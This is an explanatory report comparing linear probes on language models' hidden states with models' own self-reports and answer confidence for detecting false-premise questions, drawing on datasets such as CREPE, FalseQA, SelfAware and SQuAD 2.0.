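# Detecting false-premise questions in language models: linear probes compared with asking the model

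## False-premise questions and the two ways of detecting them

A false-premise question assumes something untrue, so a direct answer would endorse the error. For example, "When did China become a member of the EU?" assumes that China joined, and a question about the most common colour of human wings assumes that humans have wings. People easily reply that China never joined or that human wings don't exist, but language models often supply a year or a colour.

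There are two main ways to detect a false-premise question automatically. One is to ask the model whether the question rests on a mistaken assumption. The other is to use a linear probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the model computes internally while it processes the question. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested both on the same questions from real internet users, and the best probes separated false-premise questions from sound ones better than the models' own replies did. This gap has at least three possible explanations. The model may represent the false premise internally without mentioning it in its reply. The probe may respond to the question's wording rather than to anything the model has computed about it. Or the model's output may already contain the information, but the usual prompts and scores may not extract it well.

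### What a question takes for granted

Linguists call what a question takes for granted a presupposition. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a condition that a speaker would normally expect everyone in the conversation to accept already. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) offers a more mechanical test. It writes a fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object, and treats a question as a request for a missing piece. "How many eyes does the sun have?" asks for a quantity and assumes the triple (sun, has property, eye), which is false, so the question has a false premise. "Does the sun have eyes?" has no false premise, because it only asks whether that triple is true.

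The two definitions agree on easy cases but differ when no particular words carry the assumption. One question in Yu and colleagues' data asks how martial artists avoid breaking a hand when they punch cement blocks. The top reply was that the blocks are not very strong. The questioner had evidently assumed that they were, but no particular phrase in the question is false.

False-premise questions are one kind of unanswerable question, meaning a question with no acceptable direct answer. Questions can be unanswerable for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different reply and gives a detector different evidence.

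| Kind of question | Example | Why a direct answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | When did China become a member of the EU? | It assumes something untrue |
| No settled answer | Are we alone in the universe? | Nobody knows, or people reasonably disagree |
| Answer missing from the passage | Who discovered the plague bacterium? (the passage only links it to the Black Death) | An answer exists, but not in the text supplied |
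| Invented thing | A factual question about a made-up country | The question is about nothing real |
| Formally impossible task | Compute cot(−540°) | The rules of mathematics give no value |

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, warn against merging formal impossibility, missing evidence and false premises into one category, because researchers establish the right answer differently for each and models behave differently on them. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, also treat false premises as a separate category in a test suite of 20 datasets, though they concede that their categories overlap. They define abstention as any reply that doesn't answer directly, from "I don't know" to a note on what is wrong with the question. This report uses the narrower term "challenge" for any reply that disputes a question's premise, even when the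 premise is true.

Questions about invented things are the hardest to classify. A question about the capital of a made-up country strictly has a false premise, because it presupposes that the country exists, but a model could flag it simply because the name is unfamiliar, without checking any fact. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) distinguishes questions that contain a nonexistent concept from questions that assert a false relation between real things, such as asking why drinking water causes cancer. The second kind contains no unfamiliar word that a model could react to.

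### Four datasets, two of them about false premises

FalseQA, a dataset from Hu and colleagues, contains 2,365 pairs of questions. Twenty annotators wrote questions with obviously false premises, such as how far a fish can walk on the street, and then changed each one as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, a request to list software developed by Edison became the same request about Bill Gates. Pairing makes it harder for a classifier to score well by learning the annotators' style, though the edits are not always small. A question about where a tennis match was launched in the 1200s became one about where the French Open took place in 2021. Hu and colleagues note that the false premises violate human knowledge or logic and rarely appear in natural text. A detector that succeeds on FalseQA may therefore be checking facts or only reacting to odd sentences.

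The questions in CREPE are closer to what people really ask. Yu and colleagues took them from ELI5, a Reddit forum where users request simple explanations. Annotators saw each question with its most upvoted comment, so they did not have to research every topic. They discarded questions that were subjective, uninformative or too dependent on personal experience, then judged whether the comment pointed out a false presupposition. If it did, they wrote down the presupposition and a correction. Two annotators worked on each question independently, and disagreements went to further reviewers. Of the 8,466 labelled questions, 2,202 (26.0%) contain a false presupposition, including 751 of the 3,004 in the test set.

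Some false premises are plain, as in "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", since power plants do not store current. Many are implicit. When Yu and colleagues sorted 50 false premises by hand, 22% attributed a property to something that lacks it, and another 22% assumed a relationship between facts, often a causal one, that does not hold. A CREPE label records what the forum's most popular reply corrected, and the proportion of questions counted as having a false premise depends on the counting rule. Another team working with the same forum found only 10%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to that team excluding premises that the reply only partly rejected.

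Human performance gives a rough idea of how much noise this introduces. On a sample of test questions, people who saw the top comment had a macro-F1 (performance averaged over the two classes) of 85.1 out of 100. People who could search the web, but not Reddit or Quora, scored 70.9. Of this second group's 44 errors, 34% were due to ambiguity in the question or in whether the asker had made the assumption, 23% to websites that contradict one another, and 11% to wrong labels. A detector given only the question is unlikely to score near 100 on CREPE, and a middling score there does not by itself mean the method is bad.

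The other two datasets supply much of the evidence on probes but are not about false premises. Yin, Sun and colleagues built SelfAware for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). They gathered 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all independently judged unanswerable. They sorted 100 of these by hand into subjective questions (27%), questions without scientific consensus (25%), philosophical questions (23%), speculation about the future (15%) and problems with too many variables (10%). They had no category for false-premise questions, although some questions come close. For example, "How come god was born from nothingness?" assumes that god was born. The 2,337 answerable questions came from three existing question-answering datasets, so the two classes differ in source and subject as well as answerability.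 *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) objects that recognising SelfAware's types of unanswerable question is mainly reading comprehension and does not require assessing what the model itself knows.

SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that a given paragraph could not answer, while making sure the paragraph contained something that looked like an answer. Some of these questions contradict the text. For example, one paragraph states that the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed the rainforest to spread, and the question asks which extinction led to its decline. Others assume nothing false but ask for information the paragraph doesn't give, such as who discovered the plague bacterium. These made up 24% of a hand-checked sample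 of 100. Even a question that doesn't match its paragraph may assume nothing false about the world. A passage about the third IPCC assessment report can't answer a question about the sea-level projection in the fourth, but the fourth report exists. SQuAD 2.0 therefore includes some false-premise questions, but it mixes them with other kinds and judges them against a passage instead of the world.

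### How often models answer anyway

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the language model that Apple ships on its devices and lets outside developers build into their apps. The model is small, with roughly 3 billion parameters (the fitted numbers that make up a model). It gave confident invented answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, and declined to answer or challenged the premise in the other 30.9%. It wrongly declined one of the 150 sound control questions (0.7%).

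In this audit, "confident" means that the model rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. That threshold excludes very little for this model, whose stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 and did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Three openly available models of similar size confidently invented answers to between 7.3% and 26.4% of the same false-premise questions, so small size alone does not account for the Apple result. The comparison is rough, because the other models ran on a hosted service under different settings, and their invented answers did not count against them if stated confidence was below 80. Pandey and colleagues also describe their false-premise items with the example of a property of a nonexistent entity, so some of the questions may test invented things more than false claims about real ones. They did not log which version of the software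 they tested. The 69.1% figure is large, but it applies to one product over one period.

Bigger models from 2024 and early 2025, all since replaced by newer ones, had the problem too. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and list incorrect assumptions among the persistent difficulties. Averaged over all their datasets, the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 abstained when it should have about as often as the 8-billion-parameter version.

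A model sometimes accepts a false premise even though it can state the fact that contradicts it. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and it replied that they are. When they asked whether tigers lay eggs, it replied that they do not. A few hand-picked exchanges with older models cannot show how common this is, but they make it reasonable to look for traces of the fact inside the model as it reads the false-premise question.

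### Reading the hidden state

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer updates each token's vector using information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

Probes for this task usually read the last token of the prompt. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole question. The model also computes the first word of its reply from that position, so a probe there classifies the question before any answer exists. To choose which layer to probe, Wagner recorded hidden states at 40%, 60% and 80% of each model's depth and picked among them using data kept apart from the test questions.

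A linear probe scores a hidden state h by a weighted sum of its entries. In the commonest version, logistic regression, the score passes through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the question has a false premise. Training needs questions with labels, y = 1 for a false premise and y = 0 for a sound one. It looks for the w and b that minimise

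−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The first part grows when the probe assigns a low probability to the correct label. The second part penalises large weights, with λ setting how heavily. The penalty matters because Wagner trained on about 500 examples, half of a sample of 1,000 CREPE questions. A probe with thousands of weights can fit that few examples perfectly in many ways, most of which predict poorly on new questions.

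The other version does without this search. It averages the hidden states of the false-premise questions, averages those of the sound questions, and takes the difference as its direction:

d = μ_false − μ_sound

The score of a new question is the projection of its hidden state onto that direction, s(h) = d·h / ‖d‖, which measures how far the state lies along the direction from the sound average to the false-premise average. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with averages (4, 3) for false-premise questions and (1, −1) for sound ones. Then d = (3, 4), with length 5. A new question with hidden state (3, 2) scores (3×3 + 4×2)/5 = 3.4. The two averages score 4.8 and −0.2, so their midpoint is 2.3. The new question scores above the midpoint, which puts it on the false-premise side.

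A difference-of-means direction still needs labels, but it cannot tune thousands of weights to chance patterns in the training set. However, it ignores how the entries of the hidden state vary together. To partly correct for this, Du and Hu find the 100 directions along which the hidden states of answerable prompts vary most, remove them, and compute the difference of means in what remains. They reason that the removed part mostly reflects topic, format and sentence structure. They then score a state by the cosine of its angle to the resulting direction, which ignores the state's length.

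Researchers use such simple classifiers because a powerful one could work out for itself whether a premise is false, using the hidden state only as a copy of the question. A weighted sum can do little of that work, so if it succeeds, the hidden state already contained the distinction in an easily readable form. This does not show that the model uses the distinction when it writes. Du and Hu make the same reservation about their phrase "the model knows", which they use to mean only that a readable signal is present.

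Experimenters can check what a probe has picked up in several ways. One is to compare it with a surface baseline, a classifier that uses only the text of the question, for example which words it contains. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the hidden state may be adding nothing. Another is transfer, which means testing the probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on, where clues specific to the training dataset should no longer help. A third is steering, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction d to the hidden states while the model writes, and checks whether the model starts to challenge questions it would otherwise have answered.

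### Measuring the answer and asking the model

On the output side, the cheapest signal requires no extra question. A model gives every token it writes a probability, and answer confidence summarises those probabilities. Wagner used two summaries. One is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

c = (1/T) Σ log p(token t | question and earlier tokens), summed over the answer's T tokens

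If a two-token answer has probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the average of their logarithms is about −0.51, the same as if each token had probability 0.6. The other measure is the entropy of the first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many openings and low when most of the probability is on one. Both measures are calculated from token probabilities, whereas the stated confidence in the Apple audit was text the model produced. Both depend on how the experimenter asks for the answer, and Wagner's prompt included an instruction to answer in a few words, which leaves little room for correcting a premise.

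The remaining detectors are verbal self-reports, in which the experimenter asks the model about the question, its own answer, or its ability to answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two of them. For P(True), the model sees the question with a proposed answer and judges whether that answer is true. The score is the probability it gives to "true". P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, estimated before any answer is given.

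Kadavath and colleagues obtained the original P(IK) by training an additional classification component on top of the model to predict how often its sampled answers would be right. They read the result at the last token of the question, so the method is closer to a probe than to a self-report. Wagner's version is a self-report. It prompts the model with "Can you correctly answer the following question?" and an instruction to reply yes or no. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For example, if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

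A premise check uses the same yes-or-no format to ask the model, "Does the following question rest on a false or mistaken premise?" This is harder than asking whether tigers lay eggs, because the model must first find the doubtful claim in the question.

A premise check also tests a fact about the world, while P(IK) is about the model. Kadavath and colleagues distinguish their own two measures in the same way. They say that an answer's correctness is an external fact, even when the model wrote the answer, but whether the model can answer depends on the model. They add that a system trained to predict P(IK) may partly be learning how hard a question is for anyone.

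The difference matters in practice for false-premise questions. A model that has learned that China is outside the EU could reasonably reply "yes" to Wagner's P(IK) prompt, because it can correctly answer that China never joined. It could just as reasonably reply "no", because no year is correct. A question about an obscure village should get a low P(IK) but pass the premise check if its premises are true. Poor P(IK) results on false-premise questions are therefore weak evidence that a model has missed the falsehood, and poor premise-check results are stronger evidence.

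### Scoring a detector

Each of these detectors gives every question a score, which may be a probability, a projection or an average logarithm. Because these scales are unrelated, the usual way to compare detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen false-premise question above a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score sound questions above false-premise ones.

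If three false-premise questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three sound questions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of one false-premise question and one sound question. The false-premise question has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. As Kadavath and colleagues note, it does not measure calibration, that is, whether questions scored at 0.8 really have false premises 80% of the time. If a user flags every question that scores above 0.5, the original scores get four of the six questions right, missing the false premise at 0.4 and wrongly flagging the sound question at 0.6. If all the scores are halved, their order is unchanged and the AUROC is still 0.89. But the highest score is now 0.45, so the detector flags nothing, and its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, until the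 user lowers the threshold.

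## Probes and self-reports compared on the same questions

In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Wagner scored one set of forum questions with linear probes, answer confidence and three kinds of verbal self-report, so the detectors can be compared directly.

### Questions, models and prompts

Wagner drew 500 sound questions and 500 false-premise questions from the CREPE test set, leaving out any longer than 300 characters. Both kinds come from one source, unlike the two classes in SelfAware, and from the same six months, July to December 2019, because Yu and colleagues divided their data by date. The even split is artificial, since only about a quarter of the questions in CREPE have a false premise, but AUROC does not depend on the proportion.

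The five models were Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (2B), Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in 3B, 7B and 14B versions. All five are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests. Wagner ran everything on one laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory, which limited model size. To fit the larger models, Wagner quantised them, storing each weight less precisely. The 7B and 8B models used 8 bits per weight and the 14B model used 4.

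Wagner first instructed each model to answer the question in a few words. The model generated at most 24 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Wagner calculated answer confidence from those tokens and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so the probe and the confidence measure apply to the same attempt.

P(IK) and the premise check each used a separate yes-or-no prompt, with no worked examples and no chance for the model to reason before replying. Wagner does not give the wording of the P(True) prompt.

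The probes were trained on half of the questions, about 250 of each kind, and every detector was tested on the other half. The choice among the three candidate layers probably matters little, since probes at all three depths scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on SelfAware in every model.

Wagner also trained a logistic classifier on the two answer-confidence measures, using the same training questions as the probe, so that the trained probe was not compared only with untrained scores. Wagner did no such training for the verbal self-reports.

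### The scores

The table gives the AUROC of each detector on the test half.

| Detector | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Answer confidence, trained classifier | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| P(IK) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
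| Premise check | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Difference of means | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Logistic probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The lowest score for a probe trained on CREPE, 0.69, is above the highest output-based score, 0.67. But none of the detectors is very accurate. Even a probe that scores 0.78 ranks a sound question above a false-premise one in more than a fifth of pairs. A surface baseline that counts words scores 0.59 on the same questions, and a probe trained on SelfAware instead of CREPE scores 0.65 to 0.70, roughly level with the better premise checks.

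Answer confidence distinguishes false-premise questions from others at close to chance in every model except perhaps the largest. Training a classifier on it makes almost no difference, so a poor choice between the two measures does not explain the weak result.

The premise check does better, at 0.64 to 0.67 on four models, but Qwen2.5 3B scores 0.43. That model rates nearly every question as sound, and it tends to rate false-premise questions as slightly sounder than valid ones. Reversing its ratings would give 0.57, which is still below its P(IK) score, and nobody would know to reverse them without labelled questions.

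The other models also tend to call questions sound. Qwen2.5 7B gave "no false premise" an average probability of 0.93 on sound questions and 0.84 on false-premise ones. Its average probability for "yes" on false-premise questions was therefore 0.16, so "yes" can have scored above 0.5 on at most about a third of them. A user reading its replies would see far fewer correct warnings than an AUROC of 0.64 might suggest.

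A second experiment with the same model supports this and suggests how much the result depends on the prompt. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, used a prompt with a few worked examples to have Qwen2.5 7B judge whether each CREPE question contained a false assumption and then answer accordingly. The model fully corrected 20% of the false premises and treated 97% of the sound questions as entirely normal, the same shares as when it answered without the check. When Wang and colleagues added four retrieved passages to this prompt, full corrections rose to 34%, but the share of sound questions treated as entirely normal fell to 8%.

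P(True) scores lowest of the three self-reports on average, possibly in part because of the set-up. Many CREPE questions ask for an explanation, but the model had to answer in a few words and then judge those words. If it says that power plants store current "in batteries", P(True) tests whether that answer is right, which involves the false premise only indirectly.

P(IK) can work well on other datasets. On SelfAware, it scored 0.88 with Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.59 to 0.66 with the Qwen models. On CREPE, its score fell to 0.66 with Gemma and 0.63 with Llama. The logistic probes also fell, from at least 0.97 on SelfAware to about 0.7 on CREPE, so CREPE is harder for both P(IK) and the probes.

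The difference-of-means direction beats the logistic probe on all five models, by 0.01 to 0.07. Wagner does not explain why, but the small training set is a likely reason, since logistic regression had to fit thousands of weights (4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B) to about 500 questions.

Some figures in Wagner's text differ from this table. The abstract gives 0.77 as the top probe score, but the table has 0.78. The conclusion gives 0.50 to 0.54 for the trained answer-confidence classifier, but the table goes up to 0.58. The limitations section mentions four models of up to 8B. All three differences involve the 14B model, which Wagner may have added late without updating every passage, so the table is the better guide.

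### Why answer confidence fails

Answer confidence can help spot wrong answers, but it scores near chance at detecting false premises. Wagner's experiment on SelfAware offers an explanation. For each model, Wagner took 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions (120 of each for Qwen2.5 3B) and sorted them into answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions. An answer counted as right if it matched one of the dataset's accepted answers. The models got between 28% and 42% of the answerable questions right.

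Wagner then compared the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Group | Answer confidence | Probe for answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Gemma's self-reported confidence was much higher on questions it answered correctly than on those it got wrong, but about the same on unanswerable questions as on those it got wrong. The probe scores barely differed between right and wrong answers but were far lower for unanswerable questions.

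The other four models gave similar results. Their confidence gap between right and wrong answers was 0.82 to 1.03 standard deviations, while the gap between wrong answers and unanswerable questions was at most 0.32 in either direction. The 95% interval for the smaller gap excluded zero only for Qwen2.5 3B. Answer confidence therefore mostly measures whether an attempt is likely to succeed. A low value can mean that the question has no answer or that the model doesn't know the answer.

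A short calculation shows why this produces a low AUROC. The AUROC for answerable against unanswerable questions is an average of two others, one for correctly answered questions and one for wrongly answered questions, weighted by how common each is. Suppose that confidence ranks a correctly answered question above an unanswerable one 80% of the time, and a wrongly answered one above an unanswerable one half the time. If the model gets 28% of answerable questions right, as Gemma did, the result is

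0.28 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.58

Wagner's trained confidence classifier scored 0.56 for Gemma. On the same assumptions, a model that got 90% of answerable questions right would reach 0.77. Answer confidence may therefore have failed partly because the models tested get most of these questions wrong. Wagner saw no improvement with model size, but accuracy varied too little across the five models to test this explanation properly.

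The probe's half of the pattern could be a result of its training, because Wagner trained it to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, not right answers from wrong ones. To check this, Wagner retrained it on only correctly answered and unanswerable questions. The new probe still placed wrongly answered questions much closer to the correctly answered ones, and it separated wrongly answered questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

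This shows that the probe detects more than whether the model will get the answer right, but not that it detects answerability itself. The right and wrong groups come from the same three source datasets, so a probe that recognised the datasets' style would also put them together, and counting words alone gives an AUROC of 0.87 on SelfAware.

*abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with all 3,369 SelfAware questions. A probe reached 97.4% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. The model declined to answer 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its refusals did not indicate which questions were answerable. A smaller language model classified the replies, and a person checked only 15 of its decisions.

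Wagner could not repeat the three-group analysis on CREPE, because its forum questions call for long explanations and have no short reference answers to match. Without that analysis, we can only infer that answer confidence fails there for the same reason. The inference is reasonable because confidence was almost the same for sound and false-premise questions, but the instruction to answer in a few words could also have weakened the measure.

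### How large the probe's lead is

Wagner reports a gap of 0.15 to 0.21 between internal and output signals on CREPE. This is the logistic probe's lead over the trained answer-confidence classifier, excluding the 14B model, where the lead is 0.13. However, answer confidence is the weakest alternative to the probe. Anyone deciding between training a probe and asking the model needs to know the probe's lead over the best verbal self-report, which is easy to calculate from the table of scores.

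| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best self-report | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Lead of logistic probe | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Lead of difference-of-means direction | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

For the logistic probe, these leads are at most about half of Wagner's headline gap, except in Qwen2.5 3B. That model's large leads come from its poor self-reports, and its logistic probe is the weakest of the five.

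With about 250 test questions of each kind, chance could produce some of these differences. Wagner's table of CREPE scores has no error margins, but a standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives an estimate. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ false-premise questions and n₀ sound ones, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is the square root of

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

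Here Q₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen false-premise questions both outscore one randomly chosen sound question, and Q₂ is the chance that one randomly chosen false-premise question outscores both of two randomly chosen sound questions. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For a premise check with A = 0.65, Q₁ is 0.481, Q₂ is 0.512 and A² is 0.4225. With 250 questions of each kind, the standard error is 0.024. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors each way, or 0.65 plus or minus about 0.05.

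The difference between two scores includes the error in both. A logistic probe scoring 0.71 has a standard error of 0.023, and the other score has a standard error of 0.024. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.024² + 0.023²), or about 0.033, so a lead would need to exceed roughly 0.065 to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

The leads over answer confidence pass this test easily, even the 0.13 for the 14B model. Most of the difference-of-means leads over the best self-report also pass easily, but Gemma's 0.08 and Llama's 0.09 pass narrowly. The logistic probe has a clear lead on Qwen2.5 3B and a narrower one on Llama. The published scores have only two decimal places, so we can't tell whether its 0.07 lead on Qwen2.5 7B passes. Its leads of 0.04 on Gemma and the 14B model could easily be chance.

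This calculation is too strict in one respect, because the detectors scored the same questions. If the test half happened to contain unusually plain false premises, both the probe and the premise check would benefit, and the error would partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. With a correlation r between the two errors, the squared standard error of the difference becomes

SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂

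With a correlation of 0.5, a lead of about 0.047 would be enough, but the leads of 0.04 would need a correlation above roughly 0.6. The real correlation could be higher or lower, and calculating it requires each detector's score for each question.

In other respects the calculation is too lenient. It treats the probe as fixed, but a different training half would have produced different weights and a somewhat different score. The five models also aren't five independent tests, because Wagner used the same sample of questions for all of them. Still, both probes scored higher than the self-reports on every model, which is some reassurance. The evidence that a difference-of-means direction beats these particular self-report prompts on CREPE is good, but for the logistic probe it is mixed.

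### Limits of the comparison

The most important limit is model size. All five models date from 2024 and were small even then. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models are generally better at judging their own answers, so Wagner makes no claim about models with 70B or more parameters.

Results from a stronger model suggest that caution is warranted. Wang and colleagues found that when Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered CREPE questions with no instruction to look for false premises, it fully corrected 70% of the false premises and treated nearly all of the sound questions as normal. Four small open models corrected between 16% and 42% under the same conditions.

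Counting each full correction as a flag converts the Gemini result to an AUROC. In 70% of pairs, only the false-premise question gets a flag. In the other 30%, neither question does, which counts as half a success. The AUROC is therefore 0.70 + 0.30/2 = 0.85, higher than that of any probe in Wagner's table.

The comparison is rough, because Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers. Wang and colleagues checked its grading against three human annotators on about 70 questions of each kind, and it agreed with the other raters at least as well as each human did. That check doesn't rule out some bias towards its own answers. Google keeps Gemini's weights private, so outside researchers can't test whether a probe on its hidden states would do better still.

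Quantisation is probably a smaller concern. Wagner ran Qwen2.5 3B on SelfAware with and without quantisation and got the same accuracy, with probe scores of 0.972 and 0.973. However, this check did not cover the CREPE self-reports or the 14B model, which was quantised most heavily.

Some labels are debatable, which is a problem for every detector. One CREPE question asks how insects survive winter given their short lifespan. Annotators labeled the premise false because some insects live longer, but a model could reasonably reply that nothing is seriously wrong with the question. Yu and colleagues attributed 9% of the human errors they examined to this kind of disagreement about whether a false premise was important enough to correct.

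Random labelling errors would make the probe's lead look smaller than it is, because they pull every AUROC towards 0.5. If one label in ten were wrong in each class, correcting the labels would raise an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85 and one of 0.67 to 0.71, widening the gap from 0.11 to 0.14. But labelling errors are unlikely to be purely random. A probe trained on CREPE can learn what this forum's readers tend to correct, while a model answering a premise check has to guess what counts as a false premise.

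All the questions are in English, and Wagner did not test any measure that compares several answers to the same question. The best-known measure of this kind is semantic entropy. The experimenter has the model answer a question repeatedly with some randomness, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups. A model that invents a different year each time for China's entry into the EU would get a high score, even if each answer looked confident.

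*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy, using five answers per question, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Semantic entropy separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes, because models tend to repeat popular misconceptions consistently. Semantic entropy might still do better than single-answer confidence on CREPE, but many CREPE premises are also popular misconceptions, and a model might accept them just as consistently.

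Kadavath and colleagues improved P(True) on several tasks by showing the model several of its own sampled answers before asking it to judge one of them. They did not test false-premise questions, where every sampled answer may share the same mistake.

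## The view that the model recognises the problem but does not say so

One explanation for the probe's lead is that the model has already separated good questions from bad ones by the time it starts to write, and answers the bad ones anyway. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) made the original case for this view in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They found strong signs that a model represents a question as unanswerable even while it makes up an answer. If they are right, the failure occurs between the hidden state and the reply, and a better prompt or a better way of choosing the output could fix it without teaching the model any new facts.

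Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have since made the same claim, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, about reasoning models given maths problems with missing information. Du and Hu have asked a similar question about impossible maths and code prompts.

Here, "the model knows" means only that a linear classifier can recover the labels of most new questions from the model's hidden state. This can be true even if the model cannot state the label or has not compared the question with any fact. The model also may not use the information when it writes, so Slobodkin and colleagues tested separately whether it does.

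### Confident replies and readable hidden states

Slobodkin and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models: Flan-T5-xxl (11B), Flan-UL2 (20B) and OPT-IML (30B). Each question came with a passage, and "unanswerable" meant that the passage did not contain the answer. The questions came from three datasets:

- SQuAD 2.0, with its purpose-written unanswerable questions.
- Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. For the unanswerable cases, Slobodkin and colleagues paired a search with the most similar paragraph from the same article that annotators had not marked as containing the answer.
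- MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. In the unanswerable cases, at least one necessary paragraph was missing and a similar one took its place.

They scored the models' replies by F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of declined questions that really were unanswerable, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. With precision P and recall R,

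F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The scores below are out of 100. Slobodkin and colleagues trained the probe, a logistic regression, on the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the answer, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions.

| Model | Dataset | Replies, plain prompt | Probe, plain prompt | Replies, prompt that permits abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl | SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 89.9 | 91.5 |
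| Flan-T5-xxl | Natural Questions | 5.7 | 86.1 | 85.6 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | MuSiQue | 8.2 | 77.5 | 74.7 |
| Flan-UL2 | SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| Flan-UL2 | Natural Questions | 13.8 | 87.3 | 83.9 |
| Flan-UL2 | MuSiQue | 6.8 | 78.3 | 67.3 |
| OPT-IML | SQuAD 2.0 | 43.9 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| OPT-IML | Natural Questions | 21.8 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| OPT-IML | MuSiQue | 17.1 | 75.5 | 54.1 |

With a plain prompt, the models rarely declined to answer. Flan-T5-xxl had an F1 of 5.7, which means it declined only about 3% of the unanswerable searches, assuming it almost never declined an answerable one. But a probe on the same model with the same prompt had an F1 of 86.1.

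The models' less probable replies also support this view. In beam search, a model keeps several candidate replies as it writes and outputs the most probable one. Slobodkin and colleagues checked whether any of the candidates said that the question had no answer. With three candidates, this raised Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 50.1 to 65.4, so when the model invented an answer, another candidate often said that the question was unanswerable.

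Slobodkin and colleagues also plotted the hidden states in three dimensions. The unanswerable questions that a model had answered lay between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had declined. The researchers interpret this as a sign of uncertainty. It also suggests that models recognise the problem to varying degrees, and that the signal was weaker on the questions they got wrong.

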